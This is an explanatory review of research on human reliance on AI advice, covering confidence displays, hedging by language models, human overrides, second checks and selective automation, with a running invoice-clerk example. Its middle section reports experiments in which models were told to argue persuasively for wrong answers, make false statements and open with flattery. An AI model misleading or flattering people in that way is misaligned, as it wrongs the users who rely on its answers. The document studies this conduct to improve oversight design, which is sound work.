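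Under the rule, a 70% answer is not worth checking if the check has less than a one-in-six chance of exposing an error. At the 31% in the table, checking is worthwhile, but even a conscientious person will accept more than two-thirds of the errors. Accepting them is often not over-reliance in the fuller sense, because the person looked at the evidence but lacked the knowledge to use it.

### Which causes could a better display remove?

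Designers have the most to gain from making checks cheaper. If the invoice system showed a picture of the printed total next to its own reading, a check might cost 50p of the clerk's time instead of £5. Checking would then be worthwhile at any confidence up to about 99.4%, which includes the 800 answers at 95%. Recalibrating the figure could not achieve this, because the figure was already right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* makes a similar point, arguing that explanations had often failed to reduce over-reliance because they did not make the AI's answer easier to verify.

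A tool can also make it easier to accept an answer without checking it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for verifying AI-generated answers, including the source document and an explanation written by a language model. People given the explanation accepted the AI's answers more often, and relied on them more when the answer was a list or a summary, which is harder to verify. They trusted the explanation no more than the document, but they came to trust the AI that had produced the answer more. The study suggests that they may have accepted the easy answer to avoid the effort of checking. A clerk shown a picture of the printed total still has to compare the figures, but may skip the comparison if given a paragraph of reasons to accept £1,480.

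A display could also direct attention by including the stakes. If an error means losing the whole amount, a £10,000 payment at 95% confidence has an expected loss of £500, and a £40 payment at 70% has an expected loss of £12. A screen that sorted invoices by confidence alone, lowest first, would put the £40 payment at the top. If a firm pays for regular audits of a random sample of payments, the screen could also show how many of the audited answers at each confidence level were wrong. This would partly make up for the errors that clerks never hear about.

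The other causes lie mostly outside the display. A percentage does not change who loses money when a payment is wrong, or whether the manager assumes the clerk has checked it. It also does not give people the knowledge to recognise an error. Someone who does not understand the rules for counting emissions can see from a low figure that the answer is doubtful, but still needs a colleague who understands them to find out what is wrong.

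## What changes when a language model states its confidence in conversation?

The invoice system shows its confidence as a number beside each answer. A chatbot usually has no such display, so if the clerk asks one which total to pay, any sign of confidence has to come from the wording of the reply. The clerk may be swayed instead by the reply's tone, length or reasons. The clerk can also dispute the answer, and the chatbot can defend it.

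### How a reply conveys confidence

A language model can state a percentage, hedge ("I think", "possibly"), explain why it is unsure or mark the doubtful part of an answer. *U-Lens* (2026) lists these forms and notes that they affect how much people trust and agree with a reply. Other features of the text, which may be unrelated to accuracy, also influence readers. Earlier experiments cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that fluent and confident prose leads people to overestimate an answer's reliability. People also trust answers with references, even invented ones, until they look the references up.

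Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence its explanations convey to readers. They used three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. For each answer, they recorded the probability the model internally assigned to being correct, but didn't show it to participants. In the first experiment, 122 people read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was correct. The model's probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates scored about 0.6, not far above chance.

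Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. That result is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose questions spread across all levels of model confidence, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice ones right. A reader who expected a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated how well it did on these questions.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw replies that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some replies were long, some were short and some gave no reasons. People's confidence closely followed the wording, but it also rose with length, so a long explanation can partly offset an accurate "I am not sure". The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

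Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's hidden confidence. Readers' estimates were better calibrated there and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model's answer would have been right in 39%. As in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people had reason to doubt the AI but had no better answer of their own.

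Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, although only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

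A long reply can also contain several claims with different chances of being right, and a single confidence score does not show which ones to doubt. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered medical questions with a model's help. Those who saw one uncertainty score for the whole reply became less confident in their own answers but not reliably more accurate.

### Does hedging help?

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and they could open its links or search the web. For two groups, a random half of the answers contained a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but".

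| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference. They also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid them.

The random hedges improved accuracy even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong, seemingly by making people more careful. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Being able to search may explain why their accuracy improved while that of Steyvers and colleagues' participants did not.

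General caution helps when an AI is wrong half the time, but it could do harm with a more accurate one. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, random hedges would reduce accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. This estimate is rough because it comes from an exploratory analysis of small differences.

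With an accurate AI, hedges therefore need to appear mainly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much this matters. In the study, 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person told an AI, GPT-4.1, which puzzle piece to place. Participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and said whether they would accept the move. Only about 36% of the moves were right. One group saw the puzzle board, and the others had only the AI's messages.

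| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Saying exactly which piece the AI had placed helped a lot, and hedging only the wrong moves helped further, but that requires already knowing the right answers. The realistic version based its hedges on the uncertainty the AI reported when asked, and 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. Since about 64% of all moves were wrong, these hedges were hardly better than random. When they fell on right moves, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

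People's ability to tell right moves from wrong ones did not differ significantly between self-hedged messages and plain descriptions, so it is less certain that the hedging did harm than that it failed to help. The moves in the study were also harder than average for the AI.

### What happens when the model argues its case?

A conversation gives a model more than one chance to persuade. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to resist a model that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

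The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people in each group adopted its answer in that conversation.

| Experiment | Always right | Half right | Never right |
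|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback after each conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: feedback, AI advisor | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: feedback, human advisor | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, each ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. Even people who had just seen the model proved wrong four times in a row adopted its answer 61% of the time. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference to whether people adopted its answer, although participants in the second experiment noticed some difference between the models and rated the always-right one as wrong less often than the other two.

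The third experiment, with 420 students, made it harder for the model to persuade people. On the final question, the model argued for a wrong answer after the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Feedback seems to have protected people from the model with the bad record, since only 21% gave up their right answer, compared with 48% without feedback. But it seems to have made people more likely to follow the model with the good record, which had earned their trust. The share who gave up their right answer to that model was 67% with feedback and 38% without. Without feedback, the difference between the good and bad records was not significant.

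Calling all of that 67% over-reliance would be harsh. These people had seen the model proved right four times, including twice when they had been sure of a different answer. They had no warning that its behaviour would change, so deferring to it a fifth time was reasonable.

Some participants in the third experiment got only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer. Across all conditions, 17% of them adopted the hint's answer, while 42% of those who talked with the model adopted its answer. Much of the model's influence evidently came from its arguments, not from its answer alone.

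The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors who had the same instructions. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long. On the final question, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, and the difference between its two rates was not statistically significant. Weak arguments may be easier to recognise when they come from a person than when they are written in fluent prose.

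Across the experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who said they knew the subject were no harder to persuade than others. Models that began with flattery were more persuasive, though this is only a correlation.

These percentages should not be taken as rates for ordinary chatbot use. Models do not normally argue for an answer that someone has assigned to them, and people would soon stop using a model that was always wrong. Jones and colleagues also paid participants nothing extra for accuracy. Most importantly, the models showed no calibrated confidence, so we can't tell from these experiments whether an accurate "I'm 60% sure" would have protected anyone.

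### How accurate is the confidence that models express?

Older models were poor at conveying their confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes two other studies. In the first, from 2023, models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In the second, from 2025, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was serious or the user sounded anxious, which is when people may most need the explanation.

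Newer models can give more useful confidence figures when asked, but their answers seldom mention uncertainty otherwise. In a test by Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1 got 53% of puzzle moves right. The probabilities it assigned while choosing a piece averaged 97%. When asked separately how likely each piece was to be right, it gave the chosen piece an average of 55%, close to its actual accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.65.

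GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all reported more uncertainty when instructions were vague. Adding similar-looking pieces to the board caused many more errors but hardly changed the reported uncertainty, because the models often chose the wrong look-alike with almost the same confidence. When working from images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

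### What do developers ask of their models?

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. It should point out when a decision looks mistaken but respect the person's right to make it. The constitution allows reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. By that standard, a clerk who doesn't want to learn bookkeeping can leave it to Claude, but Claude should help a clerk who wants to learn.

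In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. Models should use ordinary language by default and give a percentage if the user asks for one. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

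It makes sense to rank a hedged right answer below a confident one, because misplaced hedges led people in the puzzle study to reject good moves. But these documents state aims, and OpenAI's models rarely asked clarifying questions in the same study, which suggests that they did not always meet those aims.

### A worked exchange

Suppose the clerk uploads a scanned invoice and asks a model how much to pay. The model replies that it reads the total as £1,480 but is only about 70% sure, because the middle digits are smudged. It adds that if the item prices don't add up to that amount, its reading is probably wrong. The clerk adds up the prices on the paper invoice and gets £1,840. The model mentions that a £360 discount could explain the difference. The clerk says that this supplier gives no discounts and tells the model to enter £1,840. The model does so and notes that the clerk changed the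 amount.

The evidence partly supports this. Stating exactly what the AI had done helped people catch errors in the puzzle study, and having the AI express doubt in the first person helped in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment. A stated confidence of 70% helps only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong.

None of these experiments tried the proposal to name a test that could prove the answer wrong. The nearest evidence is that links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. The test works best if the clerk does the sum from the paper, because the model might misread the same smudged digits again.

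There is even less evidence about how a model should accept being overruled. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models sometimes abandoned their assigned position. When they did, they persuaded only 8% of the people who had disagreed with them, compared with 71% when they kept to it. Some of the people they gave in to may have argued well. Still, a model that gives in whenever someone objects would deprive a mistaken user of a useful warning. If the clerk had insisted on £1,840 without adding up the prices, the model could have entered that amount and still said that it read the total as £1,480.

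## How can an override help people who trust the AI too much?

A permanent override can help people who over-rely on an AI because most of them still doubt it sometimes. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants accepted about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected the rest. A clerk who accepts everything on the screen will never use the override, but other people can also stop or reverse a payment.

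### From noticing an error to correcting it

To correct an error, someone has to notice that the output may be wrong, act on that doubt, and do so while it can still make a difference. The share of errors that people correct is therefore:

share of errors corrected = P(noticed) × P(acted on, if noticed) × P(effective in time, if acted on)

Suppose the clerk notices 40% of the wrong amounts, acts on 80% of those and is in time with 90% of the corrections. The result is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288, or about 29 of every 100 errors. The values are only illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows where most of the errors slip through:

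| Change | Errors corrected out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Every correction is in time | 32 |
| The clerk acts on every error noticed | 36 |
| The clerk notices 80% of errors | 58 |
| There is no override | 0 |

Over-reliance mainly makes people notice fewer of the AI's errors, and it can also make them slow to act on the ones they notice. An override fixes neither problem, but without one, even a clerk who notices every error can't correct any. Training or a better display can make people more watchful, which only helps if they can override the AI.

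The formula covers only wrong outputs. It leaves out the right ones that people override by mistake.

### Drivers who did not take over

Over-reliance can be a serious problem in automated cars. In *Automatisch rijden*, a talk on automated driving, De Waard describes a simulator experiment that he and three colleagues published in 1999. Twenty people rode in a self-driving car that they could override by braking. On one trip the automation failed, and drivers had to take over to avoid ending up 10 centimetres behind the car in front. Half of them never took control, about 15% reacted too late, and only the remaining 35% used the override successfully.

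In the formula's terms, 50% of the drivers both noticed the failure and acted, and 70% of those acted in time. The results do not show how many of the others failed to notice. Drivers rated this trip the riskiest, so some of those who did nothing may have seen the danger and waited for the car to deal with it.

In the test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. Then the car in front moved aside to reveal an obstacle, which the drivers had to avoid themselves. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed into it even though they were looking at it. Some drivers who crashed had not put their hands on the wheel, and only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed.

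A car's failure is harder to notice when it comes without warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites a study of such failures in which drivers braked later than when driving by hand, and another in which drivers busy with something else responded more slowly. It also cites evidence that drivers took over better when the windscreen showed the car's planned path, which can let them see a mistake before it happens.

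### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

People have overridden automated advice more readily in a job where they had time and their own evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marks an investigation as mandatory if the child's risk of being placed outside the home scores 18 or more. A screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

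A software fault fed the tool some wrong data, which made some of the scores wrong. Researchers could not ethically have caused such errors on purpose, so the fault gave them a rare chance to see how professionals respond to wrong scores in real cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to the end of 2017.

| Cases | Share sent for investigation |
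|---|---|
| All cases marked mandatory | 66% |
| Cases marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

Screeners therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels. They also overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, so the 43% should not be read as the share of errors they detected. The modest difference between the two rates suggests that they could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent.

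The results are more impressive for cases that the tool underrated. Screeners investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services in more than half of those the tool had underrated and in 15% of the others. The screeners thus seem to have avoided many omission errors, which the British mammogram readers often made.

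They had not ignored the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the cases that should have had the mandatory label under its rules, compared with 71% afterwards.

Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, which made following them less harmful. Even a "correct" score is only what the tool would have predicted from the right data, so it could still be wrong about the child. The study was retrospective, so it can't establish why the screeners did well. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the call itself and the county's records, which still held the right data, helped the screeners. The screeners had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. Staff who have never worked without the tool might do worse, which would be consistent with Bainbridge's argument about fading skills.

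### Does a second person help?

If the clerk misses an error, a colleague may catch it. A colleague who is equally good and works independently would also fail to correct 71.2% of errors, so both would fail on 0.712 × 0.712 = 50.7%. Together they would correct about 49 of 100 errors, instead of the 29 the clerk would correct alone.

People who have seen the same output are rarely independent, however. The same 95% label can reassure both, and errors that are hard for one to spot are often hard for the other. Suppose the clerk notices 40 of every 100 errors because anyone in the office could spot those 40 and nobody could spot the rest. The colleague can then help only with the same 40. Each person corrects a spottable error 72% of the time, so together they correct about 37 of 100 errors, rather than the 49 they would correct if they were independent.

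Having a partner can also make people less careful. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In simulations of a chemical plant, people checked the automation less when they had a partner. In one of these simulations, a pair together checked about as many of the automation's decisions as one person working alone.

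Cymek's own experiments had better results. In each, around 60 people searched images resembling mammograms for a rare letter E. When partners could not see each other's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. Two independent people who each find 40% would together find about 64%, so having a partner does not seem to have made people less careful.

In another experiment, some participants saw marks that supposedly came from a colleague who had inspected the images before them. The marks were perfect for three-quarters of the task and then stopped, as if the colleague had become tired or distracted. In the last part, these participants found 34% of the targets, about the same as people working alone (36%). This is a hopeful result for second checks, but the participants had no other tasks to distract them. They were also not really connected to their partners,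 because Cymek combined their results afterwards, so we can learn little from the experiments about how colleagues influence each other in an office.

In a real hospital, independent checks were rare. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital. Its rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the observed doses, but only 1.0% of these were checked independently. For 92.5%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other's judgement. The odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses did the required double-check, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well they work.

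When nurses double-checked a dose although the rules did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. These nurses may have asked for help when it was most useful, or they may have been more careful anyway. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses are less likely to double-check when they are interrupted, have a heavy workload or have no second nurse available. They also cite evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work.

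A second opinion on AI advice can reduce over-reliance without improving decisions. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some participants also saw the judgement of another person who had read the review without seeing the AI's answer. These participants accepted wrong AI advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

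The second opinions did not have to be accurate to reduce over-reliance, which fell most when the other people agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews. Given the AI's accuracy, these people can't have been right more than 55% of the time on average. Their disagreement seems to have made participants follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

In a later experiment, Lu and colleagues let participants request a second opinion. Those who did accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only if the people giving the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This suggests that second opinions work better when people ask for them because they have doubts. But an over-reliant clerk has few doubts, so the firm itself would have to select some invoices for a second opinion, perhaps the largest ones and a random sample of the rest.

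### Overrides after the decision

The clerk can also correct a payment after its consequences appear. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, for example, could reverse their first response to ice when it did not work. Even a clerk who trusts the screen completely and pays £1,480 will probably reconsider when the supplier asks for the missing £360. Skitka's results with written emergencies suggest that people can use evidence against a computer when someone shows it to them. The supplier's letter gives the clerk such evidence, and the clerk does not have to become less trusting for it to help.

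A supervisor may notice patterns that the clerk can't see. A discount might explain one payment that is £360 too low, but thirty low payments to the same supplier suggest a fault. The supervisor can then stop the system, while the clerk can only reject one amount at a time. In Allegheny County, supervisors instead had the job of approving overrides, so they could also block good ones.

The person affected often has the best evidence and the strongest reason to act. The supplier, for example, knows what it charged. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the AI rather than the person subject to the decision. Ji cites philosophical work that treats recourse as a dependable ability to reverse unfavourable decisions, not a single lucky reversal. Many of the sub-postmasters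 prosecuted in the Post Office case knew they had taken no money but had no dependable way to reverse the decisions against them.

Suppose half of the 71 errors the clerk leaves uncorrected are underpayments. If suppliers complain about 80% of these and the firm corrects 90% of the ones they complain about, the firm fixes another 26 errors. The total number of corrected errors rises from 29 to 54, more than with an independent colleague, even though the clerk trusts the AI as much as before.

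This works only if an employee investigates the complaint, rather than just reading the amount back to the supplier from the same screen. It also does not catch errors that benefit the person affected, since a supplier who received too much may stay quiet.

### Should high confidence close the override?

A firm might let clerks override the AI only when its confidence is low. In the example of 1,000 invoices, 800 answers have 95% confidence and 200 have 70%. If clerks could override only answers below 80%, they could correct some of the 60 errors in the 70% group but none of the 40 errors in the 95% group. At the illustrative correction rate of 28.8%, they would correct about 17 errors instead of about 29.

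The restriction would also prevent clerks from using what they know. As calculated earlier, when the printed total contradicts an answer labelled 95%, that answer may have only a 28% chance of being right, but the clerk would have to pay the amount on the screen. The restriction would do the most harm when the confidence figure had stopped being accurate. If a supplier changed its invoice layout and the answers labelled 95% were right only 80% of the time, clerks would be unable to correct 160 errors instead of 40.

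A serious argument for the restriction is that 760 of the 800 answers at 95% confidence are right, so clerks have many chances to replace a right amount with a wrong one. Allowing overrides in this group corrects about 11.5 errors at the illustrative rate. If clerks wrongly change more than 1.5% of the 760 right amounts, and each such mistake does as much harm as an uncorrected error, overrides do more harm than good in this group. Many people might exceed that rate. In the used-car experiment, about two-thirds of the advice people overrode was correct.

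This is a good reason to make some overrides harder, but not to forbid them. Allegheny County required approval to override the mandatory label, and screeners still overrode 43% of the mistaken labels. The invoice system could similarly require clerks to enter the printed total before changing an answer shown with 95% confidence. A clerk who had already seen £1,840 on the invoice could do this easily, but one who only felt that £1,480 was too low would have to check the invoice first.

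### The cost of keeping an override open

Letting people override an answer takes much less staff time than making them check every one, because an override takes time only when someone uses it. The double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

An override may still require a delay. Holding a payment of £1,480 for a day at 5% annual interest costs about 20p, so holding 1,000 such payments costs about £200. If an uncorrected error costs £100, as in the earlier example of checking, the delay is worthwhile if it lets people correct at least three errors among those 1,000 payments that they would otherwise have caught too late.

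The override has other drawbacks that are harder to measure. The firm needs someone with the time and authority to handle complaints. Suppliers can't be sure of keeping their money while the firm can still take it back, and a thief with the clerk's password could misuse the override. These are reasons to limit who can reverse a payment and for how long, but they apply about equally to answers at 70% and 95% confidence, so they don't justify closing the override at 80%.

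Sometimes waiting for a person's approval would cause harm. A car that brakes to avoid a collision can't wait for the driver, and neither can the automatic shutdowns that Bainbridge recommended. People may still be able to override a shutdown afterwards by restarting the plant.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Once a patient has received the wrong dose of a medicine, it is too late for an override to work, however obvious the mistake becomes. If payments were also irreversible, the suppliers' complaints would achieve nothing, and the number of corrected errors in the invoice example would fall from 54 back to 29.

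When an action is irreversible, people have to catch errors beforehand, when no consequences have yet appeared to make them doubt the AI. Pausing and having a second person form an independent view are therefore more worthwhile for these actions. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double-checks mainly in higher-risk situations, which makes sense given how much time the checks take.

Many actions can be reversed only for a while. A clerk may be able to cancel a bank transfer in the first few minutes, but may be unable to recover the money once the recipient has spent it. A firm can extend this period by delaying transfers, with longer delays for larger payments.

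The same distinction matters for AI agents. Experienced users of Claude Code tend to interrupt the agent instead of approving each step. This is reasonable when the agent edits a file and the user has a copy of the earlier version. But if the agent is about to delete the only copy or email a customer, interrupting afterwards is too late, so the user needs a chance to refuse before it acts, even if the displayed confidence is 99%.

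## When does human override make decisions worse?

An override can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In every 100 cases of the used-car experiment, people rejected about 10 wrong recommendations and 21 correct ones. The AI alone was right in 75 cases, so with those overrides at most 64 decisions could be right. If people usually override this badly, a firm that wants fewer mistakes may do better without the override.

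### How much evidence does an override need?

Let c be the AI's accuracy at some level of confidence, s the share of its wrong answers that a person replaces with right ones, and f the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

(1 − c) × s > c × f

At 95% confidence, s has to be more than 19 times f, the same ratio that Bayes' rule gave for doubting a 95% answer.

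Suppose the clerk overrides every amount that looks low for the supplier, which is true of 30% of wrong amounts and 10% of right ones. Another clerk overrides only amounts that differ from the printed total, which is true of all the wrong amounts and 2% of the right ones. Suppose also, in the first clerk's favor, that overriding a wrong amount always corrects it.

| Rule for overriding | Answers | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in errors |
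|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount looks low | 800 at 95% | 12 | 76 | +64 |
| Amount looks low | 200 at 70% | 18 | 14 | −4 |
| Amount differs from printed total | 800 at 95% | 40 | 15 | −25 |
| Amount differs from printed total | 200 at 70% | 60 | 3 | −57 |

The first clerk raises the number of errors from 100 to 160, while the second cuts it to about 18. A figure that looks low is more likely to be wrong, but at 95% confidence that sign is much too weak to act on. The case against human override is that people often behave like the first clerk.

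### The fact-checking experiment

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 1,501 members of the US public each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true or had been altered to be false. For each statement, participants saw an AI's assessment x, the probability that the statement was true, and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and learned the truth after each statement. The researchers calibrated the assessments, which came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, working without internet access.

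The researchers compared V(x), the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly, with max{x, 1−x}, the accuracy of following the AI. Always answering "true" when x is 0.8, or "false" when x is 0.2, is right 80% of the time.

Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone (73.3%). But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others:

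| AI's assessment x | Accuracy of following the AI | People's accuracy, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people were less accurate than they would have been by copying the AI. The loss was only two or three percentage points at the values in the table, but they could have avoided it by ignoring their own impression and following the AI's figure. Someone who combines the evidence correctly does at least as well on average as someone who only follows the figure.

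### Why did people lose accuracy where the AI was confident?

Participants put too much weight on their own impressions. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave each source, on a scale where 1 means giving evidence the weight it deserves. People gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.8 and their own information 1.6.

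Exaggerating one's own evidence does more harm when the AI is confident. Suppose x is 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1 that the statement is true, and the person's own evidence favours "false" by 3 to 1. Properly combined, the odds are 4 to 3 in favour of "true". With the estimated weights, they become nearly 2 to 1 in favour of "false", and the person overrides an answer that was more likely right than wrong. If x is 0.5, the exaggeration does no harm, because the AI's figure favours neither answer and the person correctly chooses "false" with either set of weights.

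The researchers estimate that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2 from combining the evidence perfectly. Correcting people's slight distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 0.5, but this made their own information only slightly worse, so laziness was not the main problem either.

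Professionals may err for a different reason. An earlier study, which Agarwal also worked on, found that radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.87. They judged their own ability fairly well but heavily discounted the AI. Both groups relied on the AI too little, like the clerk who overrides every amount that looks low, and being able to override the AI lets that mistake affect more decisions.

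### Dividing the cases

If V(x) is below max{x, 1−x}, a designer can raise accuracy by letting the AI decide. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy was to automate every statement with x below 0.33 or above 0.69 and leave the rest to people, who would still see the AI's assessment. They tested this policy, called selective automation, alongside four alternatives on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements in all.

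| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's assessments | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the assessments | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with the assessments simplified to three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without individual assessments | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the assessments | 74.9% |

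Selective automation beat having people decide every case by 2.6 percentage points, and it also beat the AI alone. It cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's assessments of the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

These thresholds would be too risky for many real decisions. At x = 0.7, the AI is wrong three times in ten, and under this policy nobody would check its answer. That is acceptable here only because the experiment counts every error equally and no error hurts anyone. The participants were also amateurs, and the test statements came from the database the researchers had used to calibrate the AI. But a more capable model would probably strengthen the case for automation. It would be confident about more statements,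 so the designer would automate more of them if people's accuracy at each value of x stayed the same.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

Findings about overconfident amateurs might not apply to experienced officials. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

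By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, and the researchers extrapolated from those judges' cases to estimate misconduct among all such defendants. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look unskilled merely for releasing more people.

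At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than chance. Of the people released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with about 14.7% if judges had picked people to detain at random. The 69% estimate has a margin of error of almost 30 points either way, but the overall increase in misconduct is much more certain.

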